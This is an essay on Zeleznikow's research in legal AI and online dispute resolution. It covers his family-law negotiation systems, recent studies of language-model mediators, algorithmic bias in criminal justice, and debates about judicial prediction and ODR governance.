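In their 2005 article, Zeleznikow and Lodder set out a general order for resolving disputes online. The system first tells the parties their BATNAs, then lets them discuss the dispute using dialogue tools like Lodder's, and then suggests trade-offs on whatever remains. If the parties reject the suggestions, they return to the dialogue with fewer issues, and they continue until they settle or neither tool helps them make further progress. If issues still remain, the parties can send them to an arbitrator or use blind bidding, in which a program compares confidential offers and settles the amount if the offers are close enough.

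The order is practical because people who know the likely court result may drop unrealistic demands before they start arguing. In their 2010 book, Lodder and Zeleznikow treated Split-Up as a source of BATNAs. Family_Winner and later AssetDivider supplied the third step, so Zeleznikow's own programs supported the dialogue least.

Zeleznikow later cast doubt on that step in an undated submission to the Australian Law Reform Commission, apparently written in 2017 or later, judging by the works it lists. He said that he and Lodder had advocated "advanced communications", but that research over the past decade, none of which he cited, had shown this was "not really feasible". He reasoned that successful online systems mostly handled transactional disputes, about money and legal details, while other disputes could not be resolved until the relationship improved. His family systems therefore advised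 on likely outcomes "rather than investigating emotions".

Most likely he doubted that software could do the difficult part of a mediator's work, which is to respond usefully to upset people. He cannot have meant that people should not communicate online, because the same submission recommends combining BATNA advice, trade-offs and facilitated communication, and criticises most systems for offering only one of them. In his 2019 retrospective, Zeleznikow listed communication tools among six parts of a good system, along with case management, triage, advice, decision support and software for drafting agreements. Communication tools are also among the keywords of his 2022 chapter, *Developing user centric intelligent online dispute resolution systems*.

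This would also explain why he told the Commission that online dispute resolution should not be fully automated. Zeleznikow wanted tools that help people make better decisions, which he and Lodder distinguished from tools that automate the process and leave the user little to do. In his proposal, software would collect routine information, explain the law and let parties test possible outcomes, but cases involving domestic violence would go straight to court.

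### Language models as mediators

Since then, language models have made the communication step much easier to build. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) described an experimental platform that used GPT-4 to reword angry messages. The sender could accept the new version, edit it or send the original. The model could also draft messages for a human mediator or, as an experimental feature, intervene on its own. The paper also cites a Quebec consumer platform on which 70 per cent of cases settled, 45 per cent in negotiation and 25 per cent in mediation. This shows that online communication can work for consumer disputes, which fits Zeleznikow's remark about transactions.

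*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with people on 50 invented disputes of four messages each. Both chose from a list of 13 kinds of intervention, such as narrowing the issues or suggesting a break. Evaluators who did not know who had made each choice preferred the model's in 22 cases and the human's in 19, and saw no difference in nine. This is nearly a draw, though the paper's headline figure, that the model did at least as well in 62 per cent of cases, makes it sound better for the model by including the ties.

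The model did much better at writing the messages. Evaluators preferred its messages in 60 per cent of cases and considered them at least as good in 84 per cent. They found them clearer, and noted that the human writers sometimes misunderstood the dispute or assigned blame, which a mediator should normally avoid. However, the human writers were the paper's own authors, none of whom had mediation training or was a native English speaker. The model also used the kinds of intervention they had chosen. Since no one replied to the messages, the study could not show whether they would have helped anyone settle.

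In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediators in live disputes. Each of the 164 participants played an online seller arguing with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, about a basketball jersey, a refund and two hostile reviews. A GPT-5 system mediated 55 of the disputes, untrained people mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator.

After the AI mediator's messages, the sellers' average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human mediators produced no significant fall. Another language model did the scoring. It agreed moderately with human raters about anger but hardly at all about fear or sadness, so the result is more convincing for anger than for negative emotion in general.

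The AI mediator also suggested trade-offs much more often, at 38 per cent of its opportunities compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. Where the two sides wanted different things, sellers scored more points with an AI mediator than with a human one. The two sides' combined points were also higher, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The talks failed in 47 per cent of disputes with the AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human one, but the groups were so small that these differences could easily be due to chance.

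Zeleznikow's judgement of "not really feasible" is therefore out of date as a general statement. Software can now join a heated argument and calm it somewhat, at least in a dispute about a purchase. It can also combine his second and third steps, since the mediator in this experiment suggested trade-offs during the conversation. Before the talks, each seller divided 100 points among the issues, much as in Family_Winner, and the mediators could see these preferences. Victoria Legal Aid's objection also applies here, because the mediators' instructions covered hostility, deadlock and unreasonable demands, but not what a court would award.

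His doubts may still be justified for family disputes because, unlike many former spouses, the sellers had no shared past with the buyer and no children to bring up with him. Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2025) argue in *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* that a mediator must understand the people and their culture as well as the text of the dispute. Their evidence comes from 14 Wikipedia contributors, who often found that AI summaries of arguments left out things that mattered to the community. A mediator between former spouses probably needs even more of this background, much of which neither spouse will type into a chat window.

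People may also be less willing to accept AI in such cases. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* reports two studies in which Japanese participants strongly preferred human adjudicators in disputes about personal relationships and were more accepting of AI in procedural ones. These studies were about who should decide a case, so they support his distinction only indirectly. Simulations are even less direct evidence. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) used language models to act out mediations based on real disputes. This is a cheap way to compare conditions, but it cannot show how an angry spouse would react.

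### Use outside the laboratory

Bellucci and Zeleznikow won their heat of the television program *The New Inventors* with Family_Winner in 2005. This led Shane Klintworth, who directed the Queensland branch of Relationships Australia, to contact them. He liked the bargaining software but wanted it to put children's needs first, and AssetDivider was their first attempt to do this. The branch also ran a national telephone mediation service, so a web-based program had obvious appeal.

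The branch did a preliminary evaluation of AssetDivider in late 2008, which led to several changes, including the cash payment and a better interface. In 2010, Abrahams and colleagues were still planning an experiment to test IMODRE, in which some postgraduate students would negotiate with the software and others without it. Bellucci and Zeleznikow had concluded in 2005 that a stand-alone system was "not commercially viable" and that they would have to work with mediators and lawyers.

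In the later submission, Zeleznikow wrote in capital letters that no current family system provided the kind of support he recommended, which suggests that the software had not become part of ordinary family mediation. His 2021 book with Wilson-Evered addresses a broader question than whether AssetDivider leads to fairer settlements.

He also told the Commission that "our technology was used on the divorce of Prince Charles and Lady Di". This was the *Daily Telegraph*'s demonstration of Split-Up, which used journalists' guesses about the couple's property, contributions and needs. The demonstration took place before the divorce, and nothing in his retrospective suggests that the couple or their lawyers used the result.

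## His views on the benefits, dangers and regulation of AI in law

### Robot judges

Zeleznikow says he took many years to give up his early belief that robots would replace judges. By October 2017 he was arguing in *Don't fear robo-justice*, an article in The Conversation, that software should support judges and lawyers but people should do the judging.

In the article, he predicted that robots were "unlikely" to replace judges, because some cases will always fall outside the norm and need a judge with advanced legal expertise. Victoria University, in a press release about the article, paraphrased him more strongly as saying that AI will never replace humans. He also recommended that AI not decide the facts of a case, because it learns from earlier cases and their outcomes.

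That reason supports the prediction better than the recommendation. Software that learns from past cases will have trouble with a case unlike any of them, but many disputes about facts are ordinary questions of which witness or document to believe. Zeleznikow made a better argument for keeping human judges in his 2019 retrospective, where he described law as a social device that reflects changing attitudes. His example was family law, which once treated children as their parents' property and now puts the children's interests first. A program trained on the older decisions would have kept applying the older attitude.

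So far the prediction has held in the courts he knows best. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Small Value Consumer Claims*, Tan, Paterson and Webb (2025) saw little support for fully automated judging in Australia or similar common law countries, and thought it unlikely. But some judges have started to consult language models. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law for a judgment, and Judge Newsom in the United States asked it about the ordinary meaning of a disputed term in an insurance policy. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein describe a loose group of scholars, lawyers and judges who endorse asking language models such questions in real cases.

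Private arbitration has gone further. The American Arbitration Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights* (2025) describes an AI arbitrator that handles two-party construction disputes from documents alone, with a human arbitrator involved. The narrow scope and human involvement fit Zeleznikow's view, but the system also pulls together the evidence, which brings it closer to deciding facts than he wanted.

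### Access to justice

Zeleznikow's main argument for legal AI is that many people have no lawyer. In the 2017 article he answered critics who feared that software would widen the gap between rich and poor litigants. He said the gap already exists because people who can pay for good lawyers will always have an advantage, and that software can reduce it a little by giving others advice they would not otherwise get. He did not think software could fix unjust laws. He wrote that for "real justice" we need to change the law, and that meanwhile "robots can help with the smaller stuff".

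In his 2023 review, Zeleznikow made the same argument about machine learning in particular. He considered it especially suitable for self-represented litigants and people who rely on legal aid. This is plausible because a family lawyer can already make a rough prediction from experience and most clients can't, but he cited no study in which people without lawyers did better because they had a prediction. The established uses he described mostly serve other people. Law firms use machine learning to filter out irrelevant documents before a trial, and police forces and criminal courts use it to analyse crimes and assess offenders.

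### Why legal data are difficult

In the review, Zeleznikow starts his explanation of why machine learning came so late to law with the data, using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 classification of measurements. Nominal data, such as the college a student attended, only name things, while ordinal data, such as academic degrees, can also be ranked. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are meaningful too. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so one person can weigh twice as much as another.

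Legal data, he wrote, are "invariably of the nominal form". This is too strong. Prison terms and damages are on ratio scales, and Split-Up itself used ranked facts, such as whether a husband had contributed more than his wife or much more. He is on firmer ground when he says that legal data often record value judgements. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court held that "separate but equal" facilities for different races satisfied the Fourteenth Amendment. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it held that segregated public schools violated the same amendment. A program trained on the decisions up to 1953 would have had little reason to expect this. (An endnote to the example states that the Supreme Court cannot overrule itself, which is wrong. It had overruled *Roe v. Wade* three months before he submitted the review.)

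Legal data are also scarcer and messier than medical data. A developer needs a varied, representative set of cases that don't contradict each other. Zeleznikow thought developers could get such a set in medicine, but that it was much harder in law.

### Bias and its sources

Most of the review's examples of harm come from American criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial program, scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. New York State evaluated it in 2012 and was satisfied with the results. Of the people COMPAS rated high-risk, 53.8 per cent were arrested again, compared with 16.9 per cent of those it rated low-risk. Its overall accuracy score was 0.71, which means that it scores a person who was rearrested higher than one who was not about 71 per cent of the time. The news organisation ProPublica later charged that the program was biased because it relied on factors that could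 correlate with race. Critics gave poverty, postcode and employment as examples. A program can rank offenders fairly well overall and still treat one group worse than another.

A Wisconsin defendant named Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing. He argued that the company's secrecy stopped him from checking the score, that he had a right to an individual sentence, and that the program improperly took gender into account. The state's Supreme Court rejected his appeal, but it required warnings on the scores and said that a score could not be the deciding factor in whether someone went to prison.

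The US Justice Department said in late 2021 that Pattern, its tool for assessing prisoners, overpredicted the risk that many Black, Hispanic and Asian people would break the law again after release. Pattern also underpredicted the risk that some prisoners of colour would return to violent crime, so lowering everyone's score would not have fixed the tool.

Zeleznikow's Australian example is the Robodebt scheme, which went wrong without machine learning. An automated check told thousands of people that they owed money to Centrelink, the welfare agency. He co-wrote a submission to the royal commission into the scheme, on behalf of the Australian Society for Computers and Law and a research centre at the University of New South Wales. The submission argued that automation suits fixed rules and can leave officials more time for the parts of a decision that need discretion. But it warned that "computers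 are not magic", and that a program which applies a bad law transparently and correctly will just apply it faster and to more people. This is a stronger argument for human decision-makers than the one he gave in 2017, because it would still hold if the software made no mistakes.

Zeleznikow is less clear in the review about where bias comes from. He cites Keith Kirkpatrick's view that the problem is biased data, not the quality of the algorithm, but also cites Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues, who say that an algorithm can produce unfair results even from unbiased data. He does not choose between these views, although his advice to select and clean data carefully would address only bias in the data.

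He also gives the case for using these tools. Harry Surden, an American law professor, argues that we should compare them with the judges we have, who are biased too. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made this comparison for bail decisions. In their simulation, an algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime, and it also reduced racial disparities. These figures are estimates, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, and the researchers had to allow for this with statistical methods. But if the figures are even roughly right, refusing to use an algorithm can also do a lot of harm.

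### His remedies

Zeleznikow thinks developers can reduce these dangers by explaining their systems' answers better, choosing and cleaning data carefully, and having people review every decision. His own experience with Split-Up shows that cleaning data is difficult. Doctoral students rather than lawyers turned the judgments into data. Family Court judges later told the team that the cases it had removed came from a "rogue judge" who often contradicted the others.

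If so, a couple who came before that judge would have received a misleading prediction. Zeleznikow adds that the team removed cases with unfair results. Removing them may be sensible, but it shifts the program from predicting what judges do towards predicting what its developers think judges should do.

He admits that there is not much evidence that explanations help either. Karl Branting and colleagues built a program that predicted decisions in disputes over internet domain names and highlighted the passages that mattered most to its prediction. In a test with 61 people, the highlighting did not make them measurably faster or more accurate. Cor Steging and colleagues found that a program can predict very accurately and still have learned the wrong reasons. Joe Collenette and colleagues had more encouraging results with a program that used explicit legal arguments about the right to a fair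 trial, which gave the correct result in 29 of 30 cases.

The review also says that crime analysis and sentencing support do not require explanation, because people make the final decision. This is hard to reconcile with its account of Loomis. A human judge sentenced Loomis, who still could not find out how the program had arrived at his score.

### Whether a prediction helps a judge

Zeleznikow thinks machine learning is useful for supporting decisions but not for making them. Floris Bex and Henry Prakken, two Dutch researchers in AI and law, think even decision support is a mistake if it gives a judge only a prediction. In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (2021), they asked what a judge learns when a program with a good record predicts a certain decision.

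A program that was right in 80 per cent of test cases can be expected to do as well in future cases only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the program was right for the right reasons. Even then, the figure describes a whole class of cases, while the judge knows much more about the one in front of her. Bex and Prakken compare this to drawing from an urn in which 80 per cent of the balls are red and the rest blue. You should expect a red ball if that is all you know, but a blue one if you also know that the red balls went in first, the urn wasn't shaken, and you are drawing from the top.

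Easy and hard cases create the same problem. If 60 out of 100 cases are easy and the program gets them all right, but it does no better than a coin toss on the other 40, it will still be right about 80 per cent of the time. The program is useless to a judge with a hard case. She has to think the case through to find out whether it is hard, and by then she doesn't need the prediction.

Bex and Prakken conclude that only the explanation can help a judge, and that it must consist of legal reasons. Several programs in Zeleznikow's review do not meet this standard. Lex Machina predicted the outcomes of intellectual property cases with 64 per cent accuracy from information about the judges, parties and lawyers, without considering the merits. Masha Medvedeva and colleagues predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 65 per cent accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. Their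 main program, which used the text of the cases, averaged 75 per cent, but only 58 to 68 per cent when it predicted later cases from earlier ones. The drop suggests that Bex and Prakken are right to worry that test results may not hold for future cases.

Split-Up does better by Bex and Prakken's standard because it uses legally relevant facts and gives legal reasons. But its reasons are separate from its prediction, so a judge who followed their advice would consider the reasons on their merits and ignore the predicted percentage, and the machine learning would contribute nothing.

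Litigants, by contrast, can use the percentage to help them decide whether to settle. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, treat this as a separate use that their objection does not cover. The objection therefore does not defeat Zeleznikow's argument about people without lawyers, although a prediction can still mislead someone whose case is unusual. In one of the three marriages used to test Split-Up against eight lawyers, paid staff did the housework. Split-Up and four of the lawyers treated the spouses' contributions to the home as equal, while the other four credited mainly the spouse without a job. A user in that marriage would have needed to know about this disagreement as well as the percentage.

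Bex and Prakken also accept that judges might make fewer errors in the long run if they always followed a good enough program. They say a legal system would then have to choose between fewer errors overall and justice in the individual case. These goals conflict less than this suggests, since fewer errors overall would also lower the average litigant's chance of a wrong decision. The bigger difficulty is proving that the program makes fewer errors, because it is trained on judges' decisions, some of which are legally wrong, and correctly predicting a wrong decision counts as a success.

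Their warning about laziness applies to Zeleznikow's last remedy. A judge who has to consult a prediction may feel pressure to accept it and may think less hard about the case. Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer usually accepts the system's predictions.

### Law, medicine and language models

Zeleznikow wrote that machine learning in law is "unlikely to ever rival its use in medicine", because medicine has more and cleaner data. Bex and Prakken separate the two fields for a different reason. A doctor and a program that look for skin cancer are doing the same task, and a laboratory can examine the cells to check which was right. In law, a judge decides the case while a program predicts the decision, and no test can establish what the decision should have been.

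The argument from data has become weaker because large language models, unlike Split-Up, learn from ordinary text and can process a judgment directly, so a shortage of coded cases matters much less. Zeleznikow did not discuss these models when he revised the review in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT.

Lawyers have also taken up the new tools quickly. Tan and colleagues cite surveys by the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, in which 15 per cent of Australian firms were using generative AI in July 2023. By October 2024, 40 per cent of lawyers in private practice said their firms were experimenting with it. The survey questions differed, so the figures give only a rough idea of the growth and don't show how law compares with medicine. But "unlikely to ever" now looks much too confident as a forecast of how widely lawyers will use machine learning. It is easier to defend for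 judges' decisions, which often have no agreed right answer to learn from.

Tan and colleagues focused mainly on consumers with small claims, who often don't know what claim they have or how to pursue it. Generative AI could help them identify the claim, fill in forms and follow its progress. The danger is hallucination, in which a model confidently gives a false answer. The article cites a study in which general chatbots hallucinated on 58 to 88 per cent of direct questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. Specialised legal research tools, which look up documents before answering, hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

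The article's point about users holds whatever the exact rate. A lawyer can check a citation, but a consumer usually cannot tell a sound answer from a plausible false one. This is a problem for Zeleznikow's view that people without lawyers are especially suitable users, since they are also the least able to notice a mistake. Tan and colleagues point out that many consumers now get no help at all, and they do not conclude that consumers should go without AI advice. They ask whether imperfect advice would be better than none and whether an older rule-based program could do the same job more reliably.

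### Governance and standards

After twenty-five years of building legal systems, Zeleznikow decided that the main problem was how to design and regulate their use. In 2019 he called online dispute resolution (ODR) the "wild west", because anyone could develop a system without regulation. In 2016, he and Noam Ebner, a negotiation scholar, had defined governance as making policies for ODR, prescribing how to carry them out, and continuously monitoring practitioners and systems, so that procedures are just and services meet professional standards. They proposed four models: no governance, self-governance, internal governance and external governance.

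Tan and colleagues quote this definition but think governance is more complicated when courts provide the service. A public court also has to respect democratic values such as transparency, equal access and due process, which a private company's complaints system may not have to do.

With Fahimeh Abedi and others, Zeleznikow developed more specific standards in 2019. Their standards for security were information security, privacy and authentication (checking that users are who they claim to be). Those for trust were knowledge, expectations of fairness and the existence of a code of ethics. A system could meet the standards for trust and still be unfair, since people can expect fairness and not receive it. A separate paper the same year proposed standards for fairness itself, in online disputes between businesses and consumers.

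Two years later he wrote about public courts. In *Making intelligent online dispute resolution tools available to self-represented litigants*, De La Rosa and Zeleznikow (2021) described providing such tools as a step towards the ethical use of AI in the justice system.

In 2021 he also published two papers on self-driving cars with Lilla Thiele-Evans, Tania Sourdin and others. One was about regulation in Australia, and the other was about who should be liable, in light of other countries' experience. Liability for an accident usually depends on whether a driver was careless, which is hard to decide if software was driving. In a 2020 paper, he, Nachshon Goltz and Tracey Dowdeswell examined AI ethics through Jewish thought. Its subjects ranged from the Golem of Prague, a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend, to "kosher" autonomous cars.

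### What holds the technology back

In 2019 Zeleznikow concluded that the main obstacle to technology in law was a failure to address users' concerns, including ethics, fairness and trust, rather than a lack of good software. He blamed the legal profession for this failure in the retrospective's abstract, but in its conclusion he blamed "the community", which presumably includes developers like him.

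The same essay attributes AI's eventual arrival in legal practice to faster hardware, and in 2017 he had also cited lawyers' growing interest in efficiency and their acceptance of the internet. These explanations are compatible, but together they suggest that neglect of users was one cause among several. Australia now has a public online service, Amica, that combines an expert system with machine learning to help couples who separate amicably divide their property. This is close to what Split-Up was built to do in the 1990s, so the basic idea was sound long before a public service offered it.

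The subtitle of his September 2024 survey in the *Australian Law Journal*, "From Early Research Prototypes to Current Usable Systems", suggests that he thinks legal AI is now practical. The survey is the latest item in Victoria University's list of his publications. The only title on that list that mentions large language models is a 2024 paper about using them to train drivers for autonomous vehicles, although his course in Granada that autumn covered ChatGPT. He seems to have written little or nothing about catastrophic risk from AI or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
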